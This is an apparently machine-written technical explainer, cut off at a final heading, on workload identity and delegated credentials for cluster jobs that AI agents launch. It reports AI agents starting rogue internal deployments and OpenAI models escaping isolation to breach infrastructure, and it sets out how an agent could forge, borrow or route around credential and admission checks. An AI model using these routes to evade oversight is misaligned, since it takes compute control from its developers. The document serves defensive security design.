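# Workload identity and attestation for jobs launched by AI agents

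## How a cluster job gets its authority, and what changes when an agent launches it

Companies that develop large AI models train and test them on clusters of hundreds or thousands of machines, most of which have graphics processors (GPUs). To run a program, an engineer writes a job specification that names the program, its data, the number of GPUs and the time limit. The engineer sends it to the cluster's control plane, the services that accept, schedule and configure jobs. The control plane finds free machines and has them start the program. Engineers seldom log in to a machine and start a program by hand.

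Workload identity is a name for a running program, backed by a short-lived credential that the platform issues after checking what the program is and where it runs. In hardware attestation, a key held in the hardware of the machine running the program signs a statement about the firmware and software that the machine has loaded. Cloud operators use both to defend against stolen passwords and compromised servers. They matter to AI safety because AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks by calling tools, now write code and launch jobs inside the companies that build them. To keep control of its hardware, such a company has to link every job to a principal and an approved request. The principal is the person, team, service or agent to which the records attribute an action, and whose permissions the cluster checks. An approved request is a recorded decision by an authorised party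 that this particular job may run within stated limits.

### How much of this work agents do

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people can oversee the agents' actions, and where the computing power goes. Drawing on that post, Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's main internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes that platform as the "most-used" one, so the count for the whole company may be higher. By August, agents' hours of interactive work outnumbered employees' by 6 to 1, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*.

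Some of this work needs a cluster. Anthropic increasingly uses its model Claude to run experiments and to automate evaluations and safety audits, according to Rai's summary of the company's stock-market filing, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. OpenAI's agents still often fail to launch large jobs on their own. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) gives their unaided success rate as 79% for monitoring training runs but only 35% for launching them. A person presumably finishes many of the other launches, and if the person and the agent share a session, one login covers the work of both. The companies reported all of these results themselves.

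### An example job

For example, an agent helping an engineer test a new model asks to run an evaluation on 64 GPUs for 6 hours, or 384 GPU-hours. The request names one program image (a packaged program with the libraries it needs) and one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced). The request does not include internet access. A colleague with the authority to approve it does so.

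This job is routine for an AI company, and on most days nobody would look at its records. But it has a full copy of an unreleased model and 64 GPUs for an afternoon, and only the limits in the request and whatever enforces them stop it from using these for something other than an evaluation.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and tokens

The enforcement relies on a few cryptographic tools. One is the hash, a short string computed from a file, 64 characters long in the common SHA-256 form. Changing one byte of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. A hash can therefore identify the exact contents of a program image, unlike a label such as "eval-latest", which whoever controls the image store can later move to a different image.

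A digital signature uses a pair of linked keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and signs a message with it. Anyone who has the public key can then check that someone with the private key signed that exact message. The check doesn't show why they signed it or whether anyone besides the owner has a copy of the private key.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name until a set date. The service that signs it is the issuer, and the service that checks it is the verifier. The verifier accepts the certificate because an administrator has added the issuer's public key to its list of trusted keys. A signed token is a short text in which the issuer states who the holder is, which service should accept the token and when it expires. Most services require only the token, so a copied token works as well as the original until it expires.

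TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, encrypts a connection and uses a certificate to verify the server's identity. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate, and each side proves that it holds the private key matching its own certificate, so someone who copies only the certificate can't impersonate its owner.

### From submission to running process

Many companies run their clusters on Kubernetes, an open-source system. The example job starts there as a request to the API server, the entry point to the control plane. The API server authenticates the sender from a certificate or signed token and reads a user name from it. Kubernetes keeps no accounts for human users, so it relies on names from issuers that the administrators have told it to accept, typically the company's single sign-on service.

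The request then goes through two checks. The authorisation check determines whether this user may create jobs in this namespace, a named partition of the cluster. It considers the type of action but not the contents of the job specification, so by itself it would treat a 6-hour evaluation and a 6-week training run alike. The admission check examines the contents and can fill in missing fields or refuse the job, for instance because the specification names an image from an unknown source. If the job passes, the API server stores it, and the audit log, if the administrators have switched it on, contains an entry with the sender's user name.

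A background service called the job controller detects the stored job and creates pods for it. A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes places on a machine, and with eight GPUs per machine, the example needs eight pods. The controller creates them under its own identity, so the pods' log entries name the controller, and an investigator has to follow a reference from pod to job to find the person who submitted it. The scheduler then picks a machine for each pod and records the choice in the pod's record. On that machine, a service called the kubelet, which authenticates to the control plane with the machine's own certificate, reads the assignment and has the image downloaded and the program started.

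The program runs under a service account, an identity that Kubernetes provides for software, and does not receive the sender's credentials. The job specification can name a service account; otherwise the pod gets the default one for its namespace. By default, the kubelet fetches a signed token for that account, puts it in a file the program can read, and periodically replaces it. The specification may also attach other secrets, such as a key for the storage system that holds the checkpoint. Whatever the program does with the token goes into the logs under the service account's name.

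Permission to create pods in a namespace normally includes permission to run them under any service account in that namespace. Permission to submit a small evaluation can therefore amount to permission to act as the namespace's most powerful service account. Administrators prevent this by keeping sensitive accounts in a separate namespace, or by using an admission check to restrict which accounts a job may name. More specific schemes that issue an identity to each workload build on the same mechanisms.

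Slurm, a scheduler common on academic supercomputers and used on some AI clusters, works more simply. The engineer logs in to a shared machine and submits a script. In the usual set-up, a service called MUNGE authenticates the engineer's user number with a secret key that all the cluster's machines share. A central controller queues the job and allocates machines, and a service on each of them starts the program under the engineer's own user number, with no separate service account. The program can read any file the engineer can read, including saved credentials, and by default it inherits the settings of the session that submitted it. Attribution is easier than on Kubernetes because the same user name appears throughout the record, but the job has all of the engineer's access. Anyone who holds the shared key can issue credentials for any user on the cluster, so only administrators should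 be able to read it.

### Where the agent drops out of the record

If the agent in the example works under the engineer's login, as it would when run in the engineer's terminal, the records look like this:

| Event | Name in the records on Kubernetes | Name in the records on Slurm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone submits the job | The engineer | The engineer |
| The cluster creates and places its parts | The job controller and the scheduler | The engineer's job |
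| The program reads the checkpoint | The job's service account, or a storage key | The engineer |

On Kubernetes, an investigator can identify a person who may not have typed anything and a service account that several jobs may share, but not the agent that made the decisions. The audit log has a field for the name of the client software, but the client fills in that field itself, so it is only a hint.

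When an agent launches a job under an engineer's login, the engineer's name on the job is weak evidence that the engineer knew about it. There is a reasonable case for letting agents share logins, since people have always run scripts under their own logins and companies hold them responsible for what the scripts do. But a script does what somebody wrote beforehand, while an agent chooses its actions as it goes, and its output soon exceeds what its owner can read. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. At OpenAI, a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, at list prices. The shared login also gives the agent all of the engineer's permissions, when the task may have needed very few, and responders can't cut off the agent without cutting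 off the engineer too.

Monitoring fills part of the gap. Anthropic said publicly in September that an automated monitor screens every action its agents take on the platform before it happens. According to Soni, the monitor made more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000 actions. A second system reviews activity afterwards. According to Mint, it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. But the launch of a 64-GPU evaluation can look the same to a monitor that screens actions, whether or not anyone approved it. Such a monitor also can't screen agents whose actions don't pass through it.

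### Rogue internal deployment

That limit matters because of the risk of a rogue internal deployment, which is AI running on its developer's hardware without authorisation. The idea comes from Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, which defines a deployment as rogue when the developer's safety measures are absent, and distinguishes models running inside the developer's data centre from stolen weights running elsewhere. METR, which evaluates frontier AI models, defines it slightly differently in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, as agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The two definitions mostly agree, but if an employee skips the monitoring out of laziness, the deployment is rogue in Redwood's sense even though a human knows about it.

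Redwood Research argues that an AI could start a rogue deployment more easily than it could do catastrophic damage. An AI that is not wildly more capable than people would need a great many actions to cause a catastrophe, and safety measures could catch any of them. Starting an unmonitored copy takes little work if the agent already has the weights and some GPUs, and those measures no longer apply once the copy is running. Much of the worry would go away if agents could do their research without touching the weights directly, but that is difficult to arrange because jobs like the example have to load a checkpoint to do anything at all.

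A rogue deployment can need little compute. Redwood Research thinks that 10 GPUs for 1 hour would allow thousands of unrestricted actions in search of a longer-lasting deployment. That is less than 3% of the 384 GPU-hours in the example. In another of its cases, a fine-tuning run is authorised for 100 GPU-hours, and the model uses that compute to run an agent of its own. Total usage on a cluster can thus match total approvals exactly while a rogue deployment runs on it, and a search for suspiciously large jobs would miss it.

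A developer knows where its machines are, so it can stop an unauthorised internal deployment by turning them all off. Turning off only the offending job is much less disruptive, but somebody has to recognise it among all the others. Asking the person or team who requested the job fails as a test on a cluster where legitimate jobs routinely have no accountable principal, because they run under a service account that nobody owns or in the name of an engineer who has never heard of them. An unauthorised job on such a cluster looks like the rest, whether an AI agent, an employee or an outside intruder started it. Redwood Research counts employees and outside intruders among the possible causes.

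METR assessed internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months. These conclusions are expert judgement, not a count of cases. The companies could also leave the exercise silently or redact what they had shared, though METR stands by its conclusions.

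Later events have made the judgement look reasonable. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own models on 20 July, a week after it ended, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signals.

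The technical report that OpenAI published afterwards says that many research workloads shared a credential for an internal service by design. A log entry under a shared credential traces an action only to the group of workloads that use it. Separate credentials make it quicker to find out which run did what, but they would not have been enough. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, before the intrusion at Hugging Face began, and its later remedies also include changes to its research network.

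### Forge, borrow and route around

An agent would have to defeat the controls to use the 64 GPUs for something nobody had approved, and the authority it needed would vary widely with the method.

Forging means producing a credential, an approval or a hardware attestation that a verifier accepts even though the proper issuer never decided to grant it. In the example, a forged approval would be one for 384 GPU-hours that no colleague gave. Forging normally requires the ability to use the issuer's signing key or to change which keys the verifier accepts. An agent that submits evaluations needs neither ability, so a company can reserve both for a separate team without hindering the agent's work.

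Borrowing an identity means acting under a genuine identity by running inside, or controlling, the workload that holds it. In this case, the colleague did approve the evaluation, and the service account and checkpoint are correct, but the program on the GPUs is doing other work. Checking signatures won't reveal this, because they are all genuine. Borrowing also requires no unusual authority, since an agent with the permissions needed for an engineer's work can often submit jobs, debug them and build the images they run. A company can reduce this risk by having someone other than the submitter approve the exact image by its hash, and by separating permission to launch an evaluation from permission to enter a running one.

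An agent routes around a check when it obtains compute or network access by a path that doesn't include the check. Its program would then run on the GPUs without passing the admission check, and even a perfect system of signed approvals would have nothing to examine. To do this, the agent needs administrative rights over the machines or the control plane's configuration. Most agents don't need administrative rights over the machines, but engineering permissions sometimes include editing infrastructure configuration. Where they do, the important safeguard is to separate permission to propose a change to the rules that jobs must pass from permission to approve it.

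## How a running job proves which workload it is

Once the example evaluation is running, it first requests the checkpoint over the network from the storage service that holds it. Before sending anything, the service has to establish that the request comes from the approved evaluation and not from another program on the cluster.

The simplest way for a job to identify itself is with a stored secret. An administrator creates a password or key for the storage service, and the job specification attaches it to the program. But a secret shows only that the sender has a copy. Copies end up in images, configuration files and logs, and they all keep working until somebody replaces the secret, which may not happen for months. Jobs also tend to share secrets, as many of OpenAI's research workloads did until July 2026. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites one estimate that 45.6% of organisations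 run their AI agents on shared keys, and another that software identities outnumber human ones by 144 to 1 in large organisations. At that ratio, replacing secrets by hand every few days is impractical.

A secrets manager, which stores keys centrally and gives them out on request, reduces the number of stray copies. But the job then needs a credential for the secrets manager, which Vega (2020) calls the "credential zero" problem in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*. Solving this problem requires a component that can recognise the job without the job presenting anything. The platform can do this because it started the job and can inspect it while it runs. It can then give each workload a separate credential that expires within the hour, so a stolen copy soon becomes useless.

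### SPIFFE and SPIRE

SPIFFE, short for Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for naming workloads and giving them credentials. SPIRE is open-source software that implements it. A company that uses SPIRE runs a central server, which holds the signing key and a registry of the workloads that may receive credentials. Each machine runs a SPIRE agent, a background program unrelated to AI agents. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how the server and agent work together, starting when the agent first contacts the server.

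The server checks which machine the SPIRE agent is running on, a step SPIFFE calls node attestation. On Amazon's cloud, the SPIRE agent sends an identity document that Amazon gives each virtual machine, and the server asks Amazon whether the document is valid. In a company's own data centre, the SPIRE agent can identify the machine using a key held in its security chip. If a machine has no such document or key, an administrator can install the SPIRE agent with a single-use join token. If the check succeeds, the server issues the SPIRE agent its own certificate.

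The SPIRE agent uses that certificate to download the registration entries for its machine. Each entry links a name to the properties a program must have to receive it. The agent then generates keys, has the server sign a certificate for each entry, and keeps the keys and certificates in memory. It can do all this before any of the programs start.

When the evaluation starts, it requests an identity from the SPIRE agent over a local connection, without sending a password or stating its own name. The agent gets the calling process's ID from the operating system's kernel and uses it to look up the program's properties. On Kubernetes, this includes querying the kubelet for the process's pod and that pod's namespace, service account and image. The agent compares these properties with its entries and returns the credential for the entry that matches. SPIFFE calls this second check workload attestation.

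The private key stays on the machine, according to Vega, and the SPIRE agent replaces the key and certificate before they expire, so the program never has to store a long-lived secret.

### A registration entry for the example job

For the 64-GPU evaluation, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE ID | `spiffe://lab.example/eval/run-4821` | The name that the job receives |
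| Parent ID | `spiffe://lab.example/pool/eval-gpu` | Only machines in the evaluation pool receive the entry |
| Selector | `k8s:ns:evals` | The pod must be in the `evals` namespace |
| Selector | `k8s:sa:eval-runner` | The pod must use the `eval-runner` service account |
| Selector | `k8s:container-image:eval@sha256:9f2c…` | The program must come from the image with this hash |
| Certificate lifetime | 3,600 seconds | The job needs a new certificate at least every hour |
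| Token lifetime | 300 seconds | A token expires after 5 minutes |

A program must match all the selectors to receive the name. The first part of the name, `lab.example`, identifies the trust domain, which is a group of workloads. Services check the credentials of every workload in the group against the same set of public keys. The parent is a pool because the entry is written before anyone knows which eight machines the scheduler will pick.

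Both lifetimes in the table are the defaults listed in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. Each of the eight pods in a 6-hour evaluation therefore goes through at least six certificates. An entry can also have an expiry date, but the reference warns that this is for managing data and is not a security feature. If the company wants the identity to end with the approved 6 hours, something has to delete the entry on time. The server's audit log is off by default, and without it an investigator may have trouble finding out who added or changed an entry.

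SPIRE can issue the identity as a certificate or a signed token. Vega recommends certificates wherever possible because a copied token works as well as the original. Certificates are harder to use on some networks, though. A load balancer between the job and the storage service may end the encrypted connection and open a new one, so the storage service receives the load balancer's certificate instead of the job's.

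### Kubernetes tokens and cloud credentials

Kubernetes can give jobs short-lived credentials without SPIRE. The service account token it places in a pod contains the names of the namespace, the service account and the pod, as well as an expiry time and an audience, which is the service that should accept the token. If the evaluation requests a token with the storage service as its audience, any other service that checks the audience will reject it.

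Such a token lasts 1 hour by default, and the minimum is 10 minutes. The kubelet replaces it when 80% of its lifetime has passed, or after 24 hours for longer-lived tokens. The kubelet also replaces the token that Kubernetes mounts automatically for its own API server about once an hour, but the API server by default makes each copy valid for up to a year to avoid breaking old software. Administrators can switch this extension off.

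The link to the pod limits the damage. When the pod is deleted, the API server stops accepting its tokens, even if they have months left. But Kubernetes normally keeps a finished job's pods so that people can read their logs, and the tokens stay usable as long as the pods exist. If Kubernetes is set to automatically delete finished jobs, it deletes their pods too, and the API server then rejects the tokens. Other services that receive a token can ask the API server whether it is still valid. If they check only the signature and expiry time, they will keep accepting it after the pod is deleted.

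If the checkpoint is in cloud storage, the job can exchange its Kubernetes token for a cloud credential. An administrator first sets up the cloud provider to accept tokens from the cluster and links a service account to specific cloud permissions. The job sends its token to the provider, which checks the signature, audience and expiry, finds the matching rule and returns temporary credentials. Deleting the pod does not cancel these credentials, which on AWS last 1 hour by default and up to 12 hours if an administrator allows it.

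The exchange also loses information. The cloud provider's rule typically refers only to the job's namespace and service account, so the provider cannot tell whether the program came from the approved image, even if the cluster checked that before starting it.

### Slurm's job credential

Slurm also uses a signed credential, but its purpose is to stop machines from running work that the controller never scheduled. When the controller starts an evaluation, it signs a credential that lists the job number, the user, the machines and the resources allotted. The Slurm service on each machine checks the signature before it starts the program. The credential expires after 2 minutes by default, which is enough time to start the job.

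Slurm does not give a running program an identity that it can show to a storage service or a database, so the program relies on the engineer's file permissions and saved secrets. A company could run SPIRE on a Slurm cluster to look up a process's user ID and the path of its program. But these properties alone would identify only the engineer's account and the program file, and two of the engineer's jobs could easily share both.

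These are the default lifetimes side by side:

| Credential | Default lifetime | Does a copy work for someone else? |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRE certificate | 1 hour | Only with the private key |
| SPIRE token | 5 minutes | Yes, at the service it names |
| Kubernetes token for a chosen audience | 1 hour | Yes, at the service it names |
| Kubernetes token mounted automatically | Up to 1 year, while the pod exists | Yes, at the API server |
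| Amazon credentials from an exchange | 1 hour | Yes |
| Slurm job credential | 2 minutes | Only to start the named job on the named machines |

### What WIMSE adds

Many of the credentials in the table work for anyone who copies them, which is a weakness. A service that receives such a token can also pass it on and appear to be the job that sent it, as SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* points out, although the audience field limits where this works. The Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, is trying to fix this.

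*WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) defines WIMSE's main new credential, the Workload Identity Token. The token contains the workload's name and public key. Every time the job uses the token, it must also send a proof signed with the matching private key. The proof names the intended recipient and is valid for a few minutes at most, while the token can last for hours. The job can therefore send both through a load balancer, and anyone who copies the token can't make new proofs without the private key.

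An intermediary could still copy a proof along with the token and reuse them until the proof expires. The best defence, according to SPIFFE, is to make each proof cover one specific action, such as reading a particular checkpoint, and to have the recipient check that the request matches that action. The recipient can also refuse any proof it has already seen.

WIMSE also defines a certificate for mutual TLS, and SPIRE's certificates already conform to it. The benefit is mainly that products from different companies can accept each other's identities. Each credential contains exactly one workload name, which includes its trust domain, so two companies can both have an `eval/run-4821` without confusion. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) lets each company decide whether a name refers to a whole workload or a single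 running instance.

In the example, all eight pods share a name, so the storage service can't use it to identify which one read the checkpoint. An optional serial number in the token helps, but SPIFFE allows a SPIRE agent to give the same token to several instances on one machine, so the serial number may not identify a single pod.

None of this was a finished standard by the end of October 2026. Campbell and colleagues' document was still a working-group draft, in a revision dated 30 October. It lists the new token as in beta at SPIFFE and at an earlier stage in the other products it covers. The group's IETF page, *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, showed seven active drafts in June 2026. The furthest along was a guide to existing practice, on which the group had reached consensus. Individuals had submitted proposals on AI agents and on putting hardware evidence into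 the tokens, but the group had not adopted them. A company building on WIMSE today can safely use the certificates, but should expect to revise its software if it uses the tokens.

### Services that check each other

The job also needs to verify the storage service's identity, since an impostor could give it a tampered checkpoint. Mutual TLS lets each side authenticate the other. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an AI agent's requests pass through a series of services that authenticate each other with mutual TLS, using SPIRE certificates that last 1 hour. The certificate on the request for a document identifies only the service that hosts the agents. Red Hat uses a separate signed token to identify the agent and the user it is working for.

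A storage service needs more than a valid certificate before it hands over a checkpoint. Campbell and colleagues explain that checking a certificate against a trust domain's keys shows only that the sender belongs to the domain. In the example, every registered job on the cluster belongs to `lab.example`. The storage service has to compare the exact name in the certificate with the name it expects, then look up whether `eval/run-4821` may read this checkpoint. SPIFFE deliberately leaves that permission decision to other software. If the company accepts any valid certificate, the job gains little beyond an encrypted connection.

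Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, reported that internal services must now verify each other's identity before communicating, as a result of a security programme that began in April. The programme also reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain model weights. Anthropic didn't say how its services obtain their identities or whether the requirement extends to research jobs. Research jobs are probably harder, because engineers and agents create them all day, while a long-running service changes owner or purpose much less often.

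### Who chooses the properties

All of these schemes assume that the properties used to assign an identity reliably indicate what the program is. If the person or agent that submitted the job could choose those properties freely, a certificate with a valid signature can still carry the wrong name.

Labels, the short notes attached to a pod, are weak evidence of a job's identity because the submitter can usually write anything in them. An entry that relies on the label "approved evaluation" matches any job whose submitter added that label. Namespace and service account are somewhat better evidence, because the submitter can pick only a namespace in which they have permission to create workloads. Within that namespace, however, they can normally pick any service account.

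According to the Kubernetes guide to good practice for access permissions, anyone who can create workloads in a namespace implicitly has access to the service accounts there and to the secrets, configuration and storage volumes that pods can attach. The guide advises administrators to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak.

If the example's entry listed only `evals` and `eval-runner`, an AI agent with permission to create workloads in `evals` could run any program under the evaluation's name. Many real systems name workloads this way. For example, Istio, which adds mutual TLS to Kubernetes services and follows the SPIFFE format, builds the name from the namespace and the service account. This is reasonable where each namespace belongs to one team and changes go through review, but much less so in a research namespace where dozens of engineers and their agents launch whatever they are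 working on.

An image hash is firmer evidence because the submitter can choose which image to run but can't give a different program the same hash. Similarly, a submitter can request a certain type of machine, but the server has checked each machine separately and doesn't rely on the job for this information. Edera's *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE* describes a further check for workloads that run in small virtual machines. The server checks with the software that launched the virtual machine, and the workload inside does not control that software. An entry can also require the exact hash of the kernel that the virtual machine booted.

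The hash helps only if someone other than the submitter decides which hash goes into the entry. If an agent builds an image, submits a job that uses it, and has the hash added to the entry automatically, the certificate proves only that the agent ran the image it built.

Even an independently approved hash covers only the files in the image, not what the program receives afterwards. Many evaluation images are general-purpose and use whatever script or settings the job specification gives them. SPIRE's properties for Kubernetes do not include the program's arguments, so two jobs with the same image and very different instructions can get the same identity. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE and WIMSE as the most mature option for authenticating agents, but add that workload identity authenticates the container and does not guarantee what the process will do next. An agent that uses an approved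 container's identity from inside that container passes every check described so far.

A second copy of the same job would also match the example's entry. To limit the name to one run, the entry can require the unique ID that Kubernetes assigns to each pod, which the submitter can't choose. The ID doesn't exist until the job is created, so the company needs a service that detects when the approved job arrives and writes the entries for its eight pods.

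That service, and anyone who can edit the registry by hand, would have almost as much power as someone who holds the signing key. Vega warns that someone who compromises the server's database could register their own workloads or add their own keys to the set that services accept. A company should not let any person or agent that submits jobs edit the registry, and the team that runs the identity system should not approve evaluations.

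### When someone controls a machine

The SPIRE agent gets its facts from the machine's kernel and kubelet. Someone with administrative rights on the machine could falsify those facts or use the credentials that the SPIRE agent already holds. The Kubernetes documentation warns that permission to run privileged pods, which have few restrictions on what they can do to the machine, can lead to this kind of access. An AI agent that submits evaluations doesn't need that permission, and an admission check can refuse such pods. Hardware evidence can reveal some kinds of tampering, but ordinary workload identity doesn't require it. Campbell and colleagues say that verifiers must not infer hardware protection from a WIMSE credential alone.

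An intruder who compromises one evaluation machine can get every identity registered for its pool. If 50 evaluations have entries like the one in the example, the intruder can get all 50 identities, including those of evaluations running on other machines. The intruder can't get the identity of, say, the payroll system, because the SPIRE server sends each SPIRE agent only the entries for its own machine, and only the server has the signing key. SPIRE has a setting to stop fetching certificates in advance, but this doesn't change what the machine is entitled to request. Smaller pools reduce the exposure, and so do entries written for a specific machine after the scheduler has placed the job.

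Kubernetes sets a narrower limit if administrators have switched on its restrictions for machines. A kubelet can then request tokens only for pods assigned to its own machine. However, clusters often run a few maintenance programs on every machine, and if one of these has a powerful service account, anyone who controls any machine can use that account. The documentation recommends giving such programs as few permissions as possible and keeping powerful ones off machines that run untrusted work.

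Slurm's usual set-up offers the least containment. The MUNGE key is on every machine, so anyone with administrative rights on one machine can impersonate any user. The controller's signature on job credentials also depends on that key.

Once administrators discover the intrusion, they can ban the machine from the SPIRE server, which stops it from getting new credentials. The credentials it already has keep working until they expire, up to 1 hour with SPIRE's default certificates, unless the services that accept them keep their own list of credentials to refuse.

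## Credentials issued to each agent, and on whose behalf it acts

The certificate for `eval/run-4821` identifies the evaluation program, but not the AI agent that submitted the job or the engineer who gave the agent the task. To record both names, the company has to decide which name an agent uses when it calls the cluster's API server, then issue a credential for that name.

### Four choices of principal

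A company can let the agent use the engineer's own login or create one account for all its agents. It can also create an identity for each type of agent, such as "coding assistant", or issue a new identity for each session, meaning one run of one agent on one task.

| Principal | What the logs can attribute | What responders can revoke alone | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's login | The engineer, whether a person or an agent acted | Nothing smaller than the engineer's access | Almost none |
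| One account for all agents | That some agent acted | All agents at once | One credential to store and replace |
| One identity per agent type | The type, but not the run | All agents of that type | An owner and a set of permissions for each type |
| One identity per session | The run, and through it the task and the engineer | One session | An automated issuer and a much larger log |

Unlike the engineer's login, a shared agent account separates people from software. But it must have every permission that any of the agents needs, so an agent that only has to read logs could also submit jobs.

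Giving each type of agent its own identity fits the way companies set permissions. In the Red Hat demonstration, the same program image runs under several names, and a new name has no permissions until someone adds a policy rule for it. But if 200 coding assistants are running, a log entry that records only the type doesn't identify which one acted.

Session identities solve this problem, but nobody can register them by hand. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that if a person has to register each agent before it acts, people will either skip the step or run their agents somewhere that doesn't require it. An automated issuer can easily handle the volume. If the 30,000 agents Anthropic had running at once in August each held a one-hour token, the issuer would sign about 8 tokens a second. The larger burden is keeping a searchable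 record that links each session to its task, model and engineer.

It is probably best for permissions to depend on the agent's type and for the credential to also contain a session number. The name in the example could be `agent/coder/session-9034`. Few organisations are close to this. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% treated agents as independent principals.

Giving an agent its own credential doesn't help if the agent can also access the engineer's. An agent that runs in the engineer's terminal can normally read the engineer's saved logins, so it can act under either identity. To prevent this, the agent needs to run under a separate operating-system account or in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and services it can reach.

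### Delegation by token exchange

The agent's own identity does not show which engineer it is acting for. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to a service, has an extension that can supply this information. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes two ways for one party to use another's rights. In impersonation, the agent receives a token that makes it indistinguishable from the engineer. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting for the engineer.

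To get a delegated token, the agent sends the authorisation server a subject token, which identifies the engineer, and an actor token, which identifies the agent. The actor token can come from a workload identity system such as SPIFFE. The agent also names the service it wants to call and the rights it is requesting, which OAuth calls scopes. The server checks both tokens, applies its policy and returns the delegated token. The engineer's token can contain a `may_act` field naming the agent that may act for the engineer, so the server can refuse any other agent.

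Decoded, the agent's token for the example job might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://issuer.lab.example",
  "aud": "https://cluster.lab.example",
  "sub": "engineer-17@lab.example",
  "act": { "sub": "agent/coder/session-9034" },
  "scope": "jobs.submit jobs.read",
  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791370800,
  "jti": "tok-58213"
}
```

The subject (`sub`) is the engineer, the actor (`act`) is the agent and the audience (`aud`) is the cluster. The two long numbers are times in seconds and make the token valid from 10:00 to 11:00. The last field is a serial number.

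At 10:20 the agent starts a sub-agent to watch the evaluation's progress. The sub-agent only needs to read job records. It requests another exchange, with the first token as the subject token and its own credential as the actor token, and receives this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://issuer.lab.example",
  "aud": "https://cluster.lab.example",
  "sub": "engineer-17@lab.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent/log-reader/session-9035",
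    "act": { "sub": "agent/coder/session-9034" }
  },
  "scope": "jobs.read",
  "iat": 1791368400,
  "exp": 1791370800,
  "jti": "tok-58377"
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and each earlier actor is nested inside. If the sub-agent tries to submit a job, the cluster refuses because `jobs.submit` is missing.

Jones and colleagues require a service to base its access decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information. A company that wants to keep a certain agent out of the chain therefore has to make the authorisation server check for that agent before issuing the token.

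Not all products fill in these fields the same way. Red Hat's demonstration puts the agent in `sub` and the user in `act`, the reverse of the standard. A cluster that follows the standard would read such a token as the user acting on behalf of the agent, and an investigator reading its logs could blame the wrong party.

### Narrowing the rights at each hop

The sub-agent's token has fewer rights because the authorisation server in the example enforces this restriction, which the standard doesn't require. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an agent may request and receive a token with more rights than the previous agent in the chain had. *Bounded Agents* (2026) states that recording a chain of delegation doesn't reduce the authority passed along it.

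The missing rule is that the server must limit each new token to rights contained in the previous one. In the example, the first token grants `jobs.submit` and `jobs.read`, and the second grants only `jobs.read`, which satisfies the rule. The server should also remove any right that the engineer lacks or that the policy doesn't allow for that type of agent. Red Hat calls this permission intersection. Under this rule, an engineer who may launch training runs can delegate to a coding assistant that may not launch them.

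Some token formats use cryptography to ensure that a later holder can only remove rights. This doesn't prevent the initial set of rights from being too broad, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that some systems have a model choose that set.

In Red Hat's demonstration, a proxy beside the agent service intercepts each request and performs the token exchange, so the agent's code doesn't have to. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) says the most common mistake in configuring the authorisation server is checking whether the incoming token names the final service as its audience. At that stage, the token should still name the agent's own application.

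### Tokens bound to a key

Both example tokens work for anyone who copies them. Two OAuth standards fix this by tying a token to a private key that the holder doesn't send.

Under RFC 8705, the authorisation server puts a hash of the agent's certificate into the token, and the cluster accepts the token only over a mutual TLS connection on which the client proves that it has the certificate's private key. This suits a company that already issues certificates through SPIRE, and Red Hat lists the standard among those its demonstration builds on. However, the agent needs a new token whenever SPIRE replaces its certificate, because the new certificate has a different hash.

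*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449), by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, moves the check from the connection to the individual request. The token contains a hash of the agent's public key. With each request, the agent sends a signed proof that covers the request's type, address and time, much as it would with a WIMSE token.

Key binding protects against someone using a token leaked in a log or chat transcript, but not against misbehaviour by the agent that properly holds the token, since that agent can also use the key.

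### Credentials held outside the sandbox

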